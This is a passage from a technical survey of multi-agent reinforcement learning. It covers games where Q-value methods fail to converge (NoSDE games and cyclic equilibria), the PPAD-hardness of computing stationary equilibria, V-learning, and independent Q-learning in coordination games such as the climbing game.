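| Send | Send | 0 | 5.14 | Player 1, from 0 to 4 |
| Keep | Send | 4 | 0 | Player 2, from 0 to 4 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first, so no deterministic pair is stable. Friend-or-foe Q also selects pairs from this table, since two players who treat each other as friends both send and two who treat each other as foes both keep.

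Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium, so at least one player must randomise. If only one player randomised, the other would play a fixed action. The first player would then have a single best reply, so it would not randomise. Both players must therefore randomise, and a player does that only when its two actions have the same value. Vᵢ(s) denotes player i's value in state s.

1. Keeping is worth V₁(1) = 1 + ¾ V₁(1) to player 1, so V₁(1) = 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so ¾ V₁(2) = 4 and V₁(2) = 16/3.
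2. In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + ¾ · 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and ¾ · 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. If player 2 sends with probability q, then 7 − 4q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.
3. By the same reasoning, V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. In state 1, player 2 gets 3 + ¾ · 4 = 6 if player 1 sends and ¾ · 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps. If player 1 sends with probability p, then 4 + 2p = 16/3, which gives p = 2/3.

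So in the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Each player's value is 4 in its own state and 16/3 in the other player's state.

Each player randomises in this game only because any deterministic choice would give the other a reason to change. This is an odd reason to randomise. In matching pennies or grid soccer, a player does so to hide a simultaneous move, but here the players never move simultaneously and have nothing to hide.

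### Two games with the same Q-values

These are the equilibrium Q-values:

| State and action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

In both states, the mover's two actions have the same Q-value, 4, so every mixture of them is a best response. The Q-values therefore do not determine the equilibrium probabilities 2/3 and 5/12.

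Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no rule can extract the equilibrium probabilities from the Q-values. For every game of this type, there is another with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different unique equilibrium and different state values. They call these games NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". NoSDE games are two-player games that lack such an equilibrium and have two states, at most two actions per player, alternating control and deterministic transitions.

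The second game adds 1/4 to player 1's reward for sending and to player 1's reward when player 2 keeps. If player 2 now sends half the time, V₁(2) is the average of 7 and 3, which is 5. For player 1, sending is then worth 1/4 + ¾ · 5 = 4 and player 2's keeping is worth 3¼ + ¾ · 5 = 7, as before. All eight Q-values are unchanged, but player 2's equilibrium probability of sending has risen from 5/12 to 1/2. Adding any other amount between −5/4 and 7/4 to both rewards also leaves the Q-values unchanged, and the choice of amount can put that probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

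A program that computes its final policy from the Q-values alone must return the same policy in both games, so it will be wrong in at least one. The same is true of Nash-Q, correlated-Q and variants with other selection rules, however long they train and however accurately they estimate the Q-values. Nash-Q is usually criticized because agents may choose different equilibria, but each of these games has only one, so better coordination would not help.

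The theorem does not cover algorithms that store something besides Q-values. In a footnote, Zinkevich and colleagues concede that an algorithm might avoid the problem by also storing state values and deriving policies from both, although they knew of no algorithm that did so. Storing both would be enough in the original game, where V₁(2) is 16/3 and the corresponding Q-values are 7 and 3, so player 2 must send with probability 5/12. But the right state values are hard to obtain, because value iteration computes them from the missing policy.

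### Value iteration goes round in circles

Value iteration for general-sum games repeats Shapley's steps with an equilibrium rule in place of the minimax value. When only one player moves in each state, the rules based on Nash and correlated equilibria both have the mover take the action with the higher Q-value. Starting from 0 everywhere, value iteration on the keep-or-send game proceeds as follows.

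| Round | Player 1: keep / send | Choice | Player 2: keep / send | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.00 | Keep | 1.00 / 0.00 | Keep |
| 2 | 1.75 / 2.25 | Send | 1.75 / 0.00 | Keep |
| 3 | 2.69 / 3.94 | Send | 2.31 / 2.81 | Send |
| 4 | 3.95 / 1.27 | Keep | 3.11 / 3.23 | Send |
| 5 | 3.96 / 2.21 | Keep | 3.43 / 2.43 | Keep |
| 6 | 3.97 / 3.91 | Keep | 3.57 / 1.82 | Keep |
| 7 | 3.98 / 5.18 | Send | 3.68 / 1.36 | Keep |

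From round 2, the choices repeat every five rounds. The two options never tie, so tie-breaking doesn't matter. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no equilibrium-selection rule reaches the stationary equilibrium from this starting point. For the rule that maximises total payoff, they prove the same for every NoSDE game and every starting point.

They propose treating the cycle itself as the solution. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players follow in order and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any stage. A cyclic policy is a non-stationary Markov policy, unlike tit-for-tat, which reacts to the other player's past moves.

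Value iteration works backwards from the end of play, so the players follow its policies in reverse order. In the keep-or-send game, play settles into a five-step loop in which player 1 sends from state 1, and player 2 keeps three times in state 2 and then sends play back. Player 2 sends because, at that point in the loop, player 1 will send again, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 sends because player 2 will then keep three times, which gives player 1 a reward of 3 each time. Over each loop, player 1 earns 9 and player 2 earns 6, or 1.8 and 1.2 per step. The stationary equilibrium averages about 1.2 and 1.1, so both players do better with the loop in this game.

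The players need to agree on the time. If player 2's clock runs two steps late, the same schedules give each player only 3 per loop.

Cycles are also easier to find than stationary equilibria. Because the values are bounded, value iteration must produce two sets of values that almost match, and the policies between them form an approximate cyclic equilibrium. If the largest difference is ε and the cycle has length k, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. In NoSDE games, value iteration reaches an exact cycle after finitely many rounds. But the theory does not bound the length of the cycle. In a second two-state game, from the 2006 slides, two players pass the turn back and forth until one quits. The cycle has 4 steps when γ is 2/3, 8 when γ is 0.9 and 693,149 when γ is 0.999999.

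### How often it happens

To see how often value iteration fails, Zinkevich and colleagues generated games at random. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each joint action led to one randomly chosen state, and γ was 0.75. After 1,000 rounds, they counted a game as converged if its values, to within 0.0001, had stopped changing or were repeating in a cycle of at most 100 rounds.

The turn-taking games had 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions, with 1,000 games for each combination. Among the games where value iteration did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48 percent had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. These made up as much as 5 percent of all games. In the other 52 percent, a deterministic stationary equilibrium existed but value iteration did not find it, so the need for randomness does not explain those failures. Value iteration reached a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99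 percent of games.

For simultaneous moves, they generated 100 games of each size, with two or three actions per player, and tried eight rules (friend, foe, Nash and five correlated variants). The rules converged to stationary equilibria less often as the number of states grew. With ten states and three actions, in 26 percent of games none of the eight converged. This figure understates how often a user would fail, since a user has to pick one rule without knowing which will work. The rule that maximises the total payoff reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99 percent of the time.

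Random games are a poor guide to how often real problems behave this way. Their transitions have no structure, a discount factor of 0.75 is low for reinforcement learning, and higher discount factors can produce cycles far longer than 100. Evidence from designed problems is limited and mixed. Nash-Q and correlated-Q converged on a small set of general-sum test games, but Zinkevich and colleagues cite Tesauro and Kephart's work on pricing agents (1999) as a natural case of cycling. These algorithms fail to converge often enough that convergence should not be assumed, but no study in this line of work measures how often they fail in applications.

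### Ways around the failure

One way to avoid this problem is to store more than Q-values. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2020) gives each player a separate no-regret algorithm in every state. Such an algorithm chooses repeatedly among actions, and in the long run its average reward is at least as high as that of the best single action in hindsight. The Q-update averages over the players' current action probabilities instead of computing an equilibrium. Because the no-regret algorithms keep running totals of past rewards or regrets, the policy depends on more than the latest Q-values.

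They tried six no-regret algorithms on the keep-or-send game. Two of them, a new variant of regret matching called RM++ and optimistic multiplicative weights, brought player 1's probability of sending to 2/3. The optimistic method, which gives extra weight to the latest reward, did so only when they counted that reward at least three times, although the theory for simpler games uses two. The other four kept cycling, and their average probabilities settled on wrong values. Yet the average Q-values approached the equilibrium ones for all six, as the theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues would lead one to expect. The result is experimental, since the convergence proofs cover only single-agent problems and a few extensions. Each player also had access to the other's current policy, which independent learners don't have.

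Another way is to change which equilibrium the algorithm computes. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) uses a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best and guard against unfavourable outcomes. The update has a unique fixed point, and Q-learning with suitable step sizes converges to it. The simplest quantal response rule shows how this avoids the tie. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ) for some constant τ, so player 1 sends twice as often as it keeps only if its Q-value for sending is higher by 0.69τ. The Q-values therefore determine the probabilities, but the result is no longer a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

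It also helps if play ends after a known number of steps, because the algorithm can work backwards from the end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that Nash-Q's values converge in such games if small errors in the stage games cause only small errors in the values of the selected equilibria. The crossroads rule above violates that condition at a tie.

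Shoham and colleagues would go further and drop equilibrium as the goal. In 2003 they asked what question algorithms such as Nash-Q were meant to answer. They argue that an equilibrium describes where learning could stop but does not tell an agent what to do before then. When several equilibria exist, the players need some outside way to coordinate, and the shared signal in a correlated equilibrium may not be available in the real situation. They prefer to ask which learning strategy does best against a given class of opponents. They also doubted that solving each stage game separately was relevant to a game that continues, and the keep-or-send game, published two years later, supported that doubt.

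The broader objection is less decisive. Someone who trains several agents together and then deploys them with fixed policies has good reason to want policies that no agent would gain by abandoning, and Shoham and colleagues' alternative requires knowing the opponents' class in advance. Looking back in 2019, Littman called the general-sum case "really really really subtle" and was not sure it could be meaningfully solved. Daskalakis and colleagues have since given a stronger reason for doubt about stationary equilibria by proving that even approximate ones are computationally hard to find in general.

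## The difficulty of computing a stationary equilibrium

Every finite discounted stochastic game has a stationary equilibrium, but in 2022 Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding one is hard in general. Even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is hard to find, although a CCE is easy to find when the game is played only once. The difficulty comes from requiring the policy to be stationary, since fast algorithms exist for policies that may depend on the step number or past play.

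### The class PPAD

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The theory of hard problems mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, but the difficulty here is finding an equilibrium, since one always exists.

The model problem of this kind is called End of the Line. It involves a huge but finite set of numbered rooms joined by one-way doors, with at most one door into each room and at most one door out. A short program lists the doors of any given room. Room 0 has a door out but none in. A path that starts there can never return to a room it has visited, because that room would need another door in, so the path must end somewhere. The task is to find a room, other than room 0, where a path starts or ends. Following the path from room 0 works, but it can be extremely long, since there are about 10³⁰ rooms if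 the room numbers have 100 binary digits. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

PPAD is the class of search problems that a fast program can translate into End of the Line. It includes the approximate version of finding a fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, and Fink's proof that stationary equilibria exist uses a fixed point of this sort. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. It is PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player, general-sum, one-shot game is PPAD-complete.

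### Why one-shot games are easy

In a single meeting in the crossroads game, let w be the probability that both drivers rush, x that only the first does, y that only the second does, and z that neither does. The first driver's expected payoff is 2x − 10w. Always rushing would give 2(x + z) − 10(w + y), and always yielding would give 0. A CCE requires 2x − 10w to be at least as large as each of these, and the second driver has two similar conditions. All four are linear inequalities in w, x, y and z, so a linear program finds a solution quickly. A Nash equilibrium also requires the drivers to randomise independently, which makes w the product of two unknown probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear.

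Players can also reach an approximate CCE by each running a no-regret algorithm. The empirical distribution of their joint actions is then an approximate CCE, because a player's regret is what it would have gained by committing to the best single action in advance.

With several states, the payoff in one state includes the value of the next state, which depends on the policy there. The equilibrium conditions therefore contain products of probabilities from different states. A stationary policy must also be optimal given the future values it produces, as in the keep-or-send game, where each player's probability of sending had to make the other indifferent. This circularity brings back the fixed-point problem that linear programming avoided.

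### Hardness with two players taking turns

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some constant ε above 0, finding a perfect ε-approximate stationary CCE (one that holds from every starting state) is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. When players take turns, they have no simultaneous actions to coordinate through a shared signal, so every CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium. The proof therefore only had to show that Nash equilibria are hard to find in these games.

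The proof translates a generalized circuit into a game. Each node of the circuit holds a number between 0 and 1, and each gate sets one node to a function of others, such as a weighted sum or a comparison. Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalized circuit may contain loops, so one cannot always compute the values in order from inputs to outputs. Finding numbers that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete.

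In the game, each node becomes a state where one player chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 stores the node's number. Each gate consists of a few states whose rewards and transitions force the right relation between these probabilities. For example, a comparison gate has to set node v₃ to 1 if v₁ is smaller than v₂, and to 0 if it is larger. It uses one extra state, w:

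- In w, the controlling player moves to v₁ or v₂ and earns a reward if the action played there is 1. It therefore moves to the node with the larger number.
- In v₃, action 0 ends the game and action 1 leads to w. The player who controls v₃ gains if the player in w then moves to v₂, and loses the same amount if it moves to v₁. It therefore plays action 1 only if v₂ is larger.

If v₁ stores 0.3 and v₂ stores 0.8, the player in w always moves to v₂, so the player in v₃ always chooses action 1, and v₃ stores 1. If the two numbers are nearly equal, v₃ may store any value, which the approximate circuit problem allows.

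The construction is simple if every state has its own player. With two players, one controls the circuit's nodes and the other controls the extra states. A node that feeds two gates can then cause a conflict, because the gates may have to give the second player different rewards for the same action. Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit to prevent this.

A non-perfect equilibrium limits the gain from deviating only on average over the starting states. This version matters for learning because agents cannot learn to play well in states they never reach. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard at accuracy c/S, where S is the number of states and c is a constant. An average error this small rules out a large error in any one starting state. At constant accuracy, some gates of the circuit used in the proof can fail without affecting the average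 much, so the proof needs a further assumption.

That assumption is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture of Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, which is that the circuit problem stays PPAD-hard even if some constant fraction of the gates may fail. It was still unproved in October 2026, when *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) assumed it. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives failure fractions above which particular versions of the circuit problem have fast algorithms, so for those versions the conjecture can only hold below those fractions.

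Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, gave a simpler proof of PPAD-hardness for two-player turn-based games and the first explicit accuracy at which it holds. With rewards between 0 and 1, finding an ε-approximate perfect equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any ε below about 0.0006. They also proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of such a game is in PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, so it cannot be written exactly as fractions.

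### Hardness with one player in control of every transition

These proofs used turn-based games, where every CCE is a Nash equilibrium, and Nash equilibria were already known to be hard to find. They therefore left open whether stationary CCEs are hard to find in their own right. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*. They proved that finding a perfect stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete in games where one player, the controller, decides every transition and both players affect the rewards. The result holds with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16.

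In their construction, each node of a circuit is again a state, but both players act there. The other player, called the reward player, earns 1 for matching the controller's action. The controller earns 1 whenever the reward player plays action 1, so its own action affects its payoff only through the next state. A node has value 1 if the reward player plays action 1 there with probability at least 3/4, value 0 if that probability is at most 1/4, and is undecided otherwise.

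In the state that represents a NOT gate's output, the controller's action 0 leads to the input's state, and action 1 leads to a state that gives it a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. The discount factor is 1/16, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. If the input is 0, its state is worth at most 0.30 to the controller, which is less than 1/2, so the controller plays action 1. The reward player copies it, and the output is 1. If the input is 1, its state is worth at least 0.70, so the controller plays action 0 and the output is 0. Other gates use different fixed rewards. This works at any accuracy ε below 1/65,536. The results for non-perfect equilibria again rely on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture at constant accuracy. Without it, they require an accuracy that shrinks as the inverse square of the number of states.

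These games can have equilibria that don't reduce to Nash equilibria. In one state of an example by Farina and colleagues, the shared signal tells both players to choose action 0 with probability 4/5 and both to choose action 1 with probability 1/5, so they always match. If they randomised independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 68 percent of the time, and the reward player would do better by always choosing action 0, which matches 80 percent of the time. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on alternating control or on every CCE reducing to a Nash equilibrium, but it does depend on both players affecting the rewards. If the controller doesn't affect them, the problem is easy, because the other player can solve each state separately and the controller then faces an ordinary MDP.

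Single-controller games also become easy after a small change to the policy class, which lets the players draw one shared random seed before play starts. Each player can then run a no-regret algorithm whose choices are whole stationary policies, which is feasible because only the controller affects which states the game visits. Training produces a list of policy pairs, and the seed picks one pair for the players to follow for the rest of the game. At the crossroads, this would be like tossing a coin once to decide who always has right of way, whereas a stationary Markov CCE uses a traffic light that is random at every meeting.

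Each pair on the list is stationary, but the overall rule is not Markov, because the seed links the players' behaviour across states and visits to the same state. Farina and colleagues make this argument only for single-controller games. In several more general settings, no-regret learning over policies is intractable.

### Policies that depend on time or history

If the rules of the game are known and the policy may depend on the step number, backward induction finds an approximate CCE. It cuts the game off after H steps, with H about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ), so that later rewards hardly matter. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, and a linear program finds a CCE for it. The payoffs from that CCE become the state values for the step before, and the procedure repeats back to the first step. This avoids the circularity because each step uses only values that are already final.

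The resulting policy is time-dependent, with a separate rule for every step. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it has about 460 rules per state. The agents also have to agree on the time. Each linear program has one unknown per joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, found a way to learn a CCE from experience without this exponential growth. Their algorithm is for games that last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each agent runs it separately and never needs to see the others' actions:

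1. For every state s and step h, set the value estimate Vₕ(s) to H + 1 − h, the most an agent could still earn, and give all actions equal probability.
2. In state s at step h, draw an action, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Move Vₕ(s) towards r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) plus a bonus that shrinks with repeated visits. On the t-th visit the learning rate is (H + 1)/(H + t). Never let the estimate exceed H + 1 − h.
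4. Give the action and its loss, (H − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′))/H, to a no-regret algorithm that handles only this state and step. It updates the action probabilities.

V-learning's no-regret algorithm is an adversarial bandit algorithm. Its guarantee holds even if the payoff of each action changes arbitrarily between visits, as it can when the other agents are learning. V-learning also stores values of states rather than of joint actions, which keeps its tables small.

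Ignoring logarithmic factors, V-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes to find an ε-approximate CCE, where A is the largest number of actions that any single agent has. With ten agents and ten actions each, A is 10, while the bound for earlier methods contained the number of joint actions, which is 10 billion.

To use what they have learned, the agents pick a random training episode k. At each step, they pick one of their visits to the current state before episode k, favouring recent ones, and follow the policies they used then. They then set k to the episode of that visit. A shared random seed makes all agents pick the same visits, so their separately learned policies are coordinated.

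This policy is history-dependent because k depends on the states visited so far, and each agent has to store its policies from the whole of training. With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and an ε of 1, the bound is about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants, and each agent stores up to a trillion numbers. Storing one agent's time-dependent Markov policy takes 10,000 numbers.

Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm SPoCMAR returns a time-dependent Markov policy instead. V-learning updates every step's values at the same time, while SPoCMAR learns the last step first and finishes it before moving on to the one before. It works in stages:

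1. Starting with the last step, the agents follow policies saved from earlier stages, as well as a uniformly random one, to reach as many states as possible.
2. At the step they are learning, each agent runs a new no-regret algorithm in each state. The joint actions they play become the policy for that state and step, and their average return becomes its value.
3. They repeat this for each earlier step, using the values they have just found. States that they cannot yet reach reliably count as paying the maximum reward, as in R-Max.
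4. They run the finished policy. If it often reaches states that no saved policy reached at that step, they save it and start a new stage. Otherwise they return it.

This takes much more data. The bound is on the order of H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, a billion times the bound for V-learning in the example above. The agents also need shared random numbers during training, while V-learning needs them only afterwards. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε³ to 1/ε² while still returning a time-dependent Markov policy. Its algorithm also works when linear functions replace the tables.

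V-learning can also find correlated equilibria if it uses a stronger kind of no-regret algorithm, and it finds Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. In general-sum games with simultaneous moves, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for time-dependent policies, because it is already PPAD-hard in a one-shot game. In turn-based games, backward induction finds a Nash equilibrium, since the player who moves in each state only has to pick its best action.

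### What the hardness results mean for training

Learning an equilibrium from experience is at least as hard as computing one, because anyone who knows the game's rules can simulate the experience. So unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, no training method can guarantee an accurate stationary equilibrium in reasonable time in every general-sum game. A proof of fast convergence to a stationary equilibrium can therefore only cover special classes of games, such as those in which independent learners provably converge.

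The hardness results don't show that typical games are hard to solve. Their proofs use games that encode circuits, and these games are only known to be hard at accuracies such as 0.0006 or 1/65,536. The proofs don't show that it is hard to find a policy from which no player can gain more than 1 percent of the reward range. Hansen and Nie's proof implies that Lemke's algorithm can in principle solve two-player turn-based games exactly. Lemke's algorithm is a pivoting method like the simplex method for linear programs, which is usually fast even though its worst cases are very slow.

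Many failures in small games are also better explained by the choice of algorithm than by hardness. About half of the random turn-taking games on which Zinkevich and colleagues saw value iteration fail had a deterministic stationary equilibrium. These games had at most five states and ten actions per state, so a program could have found that equilibrium by checking at most 100,000 combinations of policies.

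An equilibrium is much easier to check than to find, because checking only requires solving one MDP per agent, with the other agents' policies held fixed. In games too large for that, one can train a challenger against the fixed policies, as Littman did in grid soccer. The challenger's improvement gives a lower bound on what an agent could gain by deviating.

Many training tasks have a fixed length, so agents can easily be given the step number as an input, which allows time-dependent policies. Time-dependent policies alone don't make general-sum games with simultaneous moves easy to solve, because the fast methods for these games also need shared randomness when the agents act. Agents that randomise independently are limited to Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute in such games whether or not policies can depend on the step number.

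## Independent Q-learning in pursuit and coordination games

In independent Q-learning, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions, as Littman's Q-learners did in grid soccer. The agents lose the convergence guarantee that Q-learning has against fixed opponents. The problem is clearest in cooperative games, where the agents share a goal and can still fail to reach it.

### The update and its moving target

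Agent i applies the single-agent update to a table over its own actions:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ]

Because r and s′ also depend on the other agents' actions, the entry moves on average towards this target:

Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [ rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b) ]

The other agents' policies supply the weights in the first sum, so the target moves whenever those policies change.

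Suppose the crossroads game is played once a day, with no discounted future value in the learning target. A driver whose partner always yields learns that rushing is worth 2. If the partner starts to rush, the target for rushing drops to −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the driver's estimate falls to 0.8 after one crash and to −0.28 after two, and the driver then prefers to yield. But the partner has had the same two crashes, and if it also goes back to yielding, the target for rushing is 2 again and both drivers' estimates are wrong.

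### Tan's hunters

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, asked how much independent learners lose by not communicating. Hunters chased randomly moving prey on a small grid, receiving a reward for each capture and a small penalty for every other move. A hunter's state was the relative position of the nearest prey within its limited visual field, such as (−2, 2). It chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where a high temperature T makes choices nearly random and a low one makes them nearly greedy.

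Independent hunters learned to catch prey much faster than hunters that moved at random. Tan then let two hunters share three kinds of information.

- **Sensations.** Each hunter told the other what it saw. With the widest visual field, this shortened the hunt both during training and in tests afterwards. With the narrowest, it made training slower and left test results unchanged, because a short-sighted hunter could not stay near a prey long enough for its partner to catch up.
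- **Episodes.** A hunter that made a capture sent the whole sequence of steps to its partner, which replayed it to update its own table.
- **Policies.** The hunters used a single table, or averaged their two tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps.

Sharing episodes or policies sped up early learning, but independent hunters eventually reached the same level. Episodes from an expert hunter helped most.

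Independent hunters did fall permanently behind cooperating ones when a capture needed two hunters at or next to the prey. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter tended to choose its own prey, and the hunters failed whenever they chose different ones. Their results kept fluctuating. Hunters that could also see their partner's position had many more states to learn and started more slowly, but they soon overtook the independent hunters. Those that also shared what they saw started even more slowly but finished best. The order was the same with only one prey.

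Missing information explains most of this result. A hunter that cannot see its partner gets different results from the same observation even if the partner's policy never changes. Independent Q-learning worked considerably better when each hunter's input included its partner's position, even though the hunters still learned separate tables over their own actions.

### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) avoided hidden information by studying matrix games, which have one state. In their climbing game, agent A picks a column, agent B picks a row, and both receive the number in that cell as their reward.

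| | A plays a₀ | A plays a₁ | A plays a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b₁ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training both agents act almost at random. Against a random partner, A's actions a₀, a₁ and a₂ have average payoffs of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and B's three actions have average payoffs of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Each agent therefore learns to prefer its third action, and the pair settles on the joint action worth 5.

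As exploration fades, the agents raise their reward part of the way toward 11. While A keeps playing a₂, B learns that b₁ gives 6 instead of 5 and switches to it. A then switches to a₁, which gives 7 instead of 6. They stay at (a₁, b₁) because either agent would lower the reward by changing its action alone, and moving to a₀ or b₀ brings a penalty of 30. To reach 11, both would have to change their actions at the same time.

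This tendency to avoid the best joint action because its individual actions earn low rewards when partners act differently is called relative overgeneralisation. If B splits its remaining choices evenly between b₁ and b₂, a₀ becomes A's best action only when B plays b₀ about 65 percent of the time. A partner that is still learning has no reason to play b₀ that often. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call the same effect a "shadowed equilibrium".

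The penalty game can also give agents a reason to avoid the best outcomes. Both agents get 10 if they both play their first action or both play their third, and a penalty k if one plays the first and the other the third. They get 2 if both play the middle action, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the first and third actions average (10 + k)/3 and the middle one averages 2/3, so the middle action looks best whenever k is below −8. Even without a penalty, the agents have to settle on the same one of two equally good outcomes.

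Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which see the partner's action and keep a Q-value for every joint action. In a simple game with a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, these agents learned to coordinate only slightly faster than independent learners. In the penalty game, severe penalties made both kinds of learner less likely to reach the best outcomes.

The extra information made little difference because a joint-action learner averaged its Q-values, weighting them by its estimate of how often its partner played each action. This average is roughly the value that an independent learner finds by trial and error. Against a random partner, A's averages are again −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, even though A's table contains the 11. A's estimates of its partner's play also change slowly, since A must see b₁ many times to outweigh a long record of b₂.

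A different exploration rule can make use of the table of joint-action Q-values. In preliminary tests on the penalty game with k = −10, Claus and Boutilier had each agent rate an action by its best possible result, multiplied by the estimated chance that the partner would play the matching action. The pair reached a reward of 10 every time. Agents that rated actions by the best possible result alone did badly, because they could not tell which of the two good outcomes the other was aiming for. Independent learners cannot use this method, because they have no Q-values for joint actions.

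### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

Independent learners can avoid relative overgeneralisation by giving less weight to bad results, on the assumption that a partner's exploration caused them. Matignon and colleagues reviewed several ways of doing this.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, is the most extreme of these methods because it raises an estimate when a result is better than expected and ignores every worse result. In the climbing game, A's three estimates become 11, 7 and 6, and B's become 11, 7 and 5, so each agent chooses its half of the best joint action. To handle ties, an agent changes its policy only when it finds a strict improvement. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the algorithm finds optimal policies in deterministic cooperative games.

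Optimistic learning is vulnerable to noisy rewards. Suppose that (a₁, b₁) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7. An optimistic agent records 14, which is higher than 11, and never corrects the mistake.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses a learning rate α when the new result is higher than the current estimate and a smaller rate β when it is lower. With small steps, an estimate settles where the upward and downward updates balance. Against a random partner, with β a tenth of α, the balance for a₀ is (11 − Q) = 0.1 [(Q + 30) + Q], which gives Q = 6.7. The same calculation gives 3.3 for a₁ and 5.4 for a₂, so A now prefers a₀. B's estimates are 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, so B prefers b₀. Noise still causes errors, though smaller ones. For example, the estimate for an action that yields 14 or 0 with equal odds settles at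 about 12.7.

Lenient learning, proposed by Panait and colleagues in 2006, makes an agent less optimistic over time. Each action has its own temperature, which falls whenever the agent chooses that action. While an action's temperature is high, the agent ignores most poor results from it. Later the agent takes them into account, so its estimates become accurate once its partners have mostly stopped exploring. The schedules for leniency and exploration interact, and Matignon and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because they judged it too hard to tune.

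Matignon and colleagues tested recursive FMQ, their own improvement on a method by Kapetanakis and Kudenko. Recursive FMQ records how often an action earns its highest reward so far, and uses that frequency to set a value between the action's average reward and its maximum. WoLF-PHC, by Bowling and Veloso, changes its policy slowly when it is doing better than its past average and quickly when it is doing worse. The table shows how often each method ended on the best joint action, over 500 runs per game. Only one joint action has a random reward in the partly noisy climbing game, while all do in the fully noisy one. A dash means that they did not test that combination.

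| Method | Penalty game, k = 0 | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, partly noisy | Climbing, fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 100% | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed (optimistic) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

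The 97 percent success rate overstates plain Q-learning's reliability, because it depended heavily on how exploration was tuned. Matignon and colleagues tuned each method's exploration by trial and error. For plain Q-learning, they started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a constant after every round. In the penalty game with k = −100, the success rate was 0 percent with a constant of 0.9, 62 percent with 0.99, 97 percent with 0.997 and 73 percent with 0.998. Hysteretic learners also needed a tuned schedule, but distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ worked with a constant exploration rate.

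More agents make the problem harder because at least one of them is exploring more often. If five agents each explore 10 percent of the time, at least one explores in 41 percent of rounds. In a five-agent penalty game with noisy rewards, plain Q-learning succeeded in 10 percent of runs, distributed Q-learning in none, hysteretic learning in 56 percent and recursive FMQ in 94 percent. But recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state.

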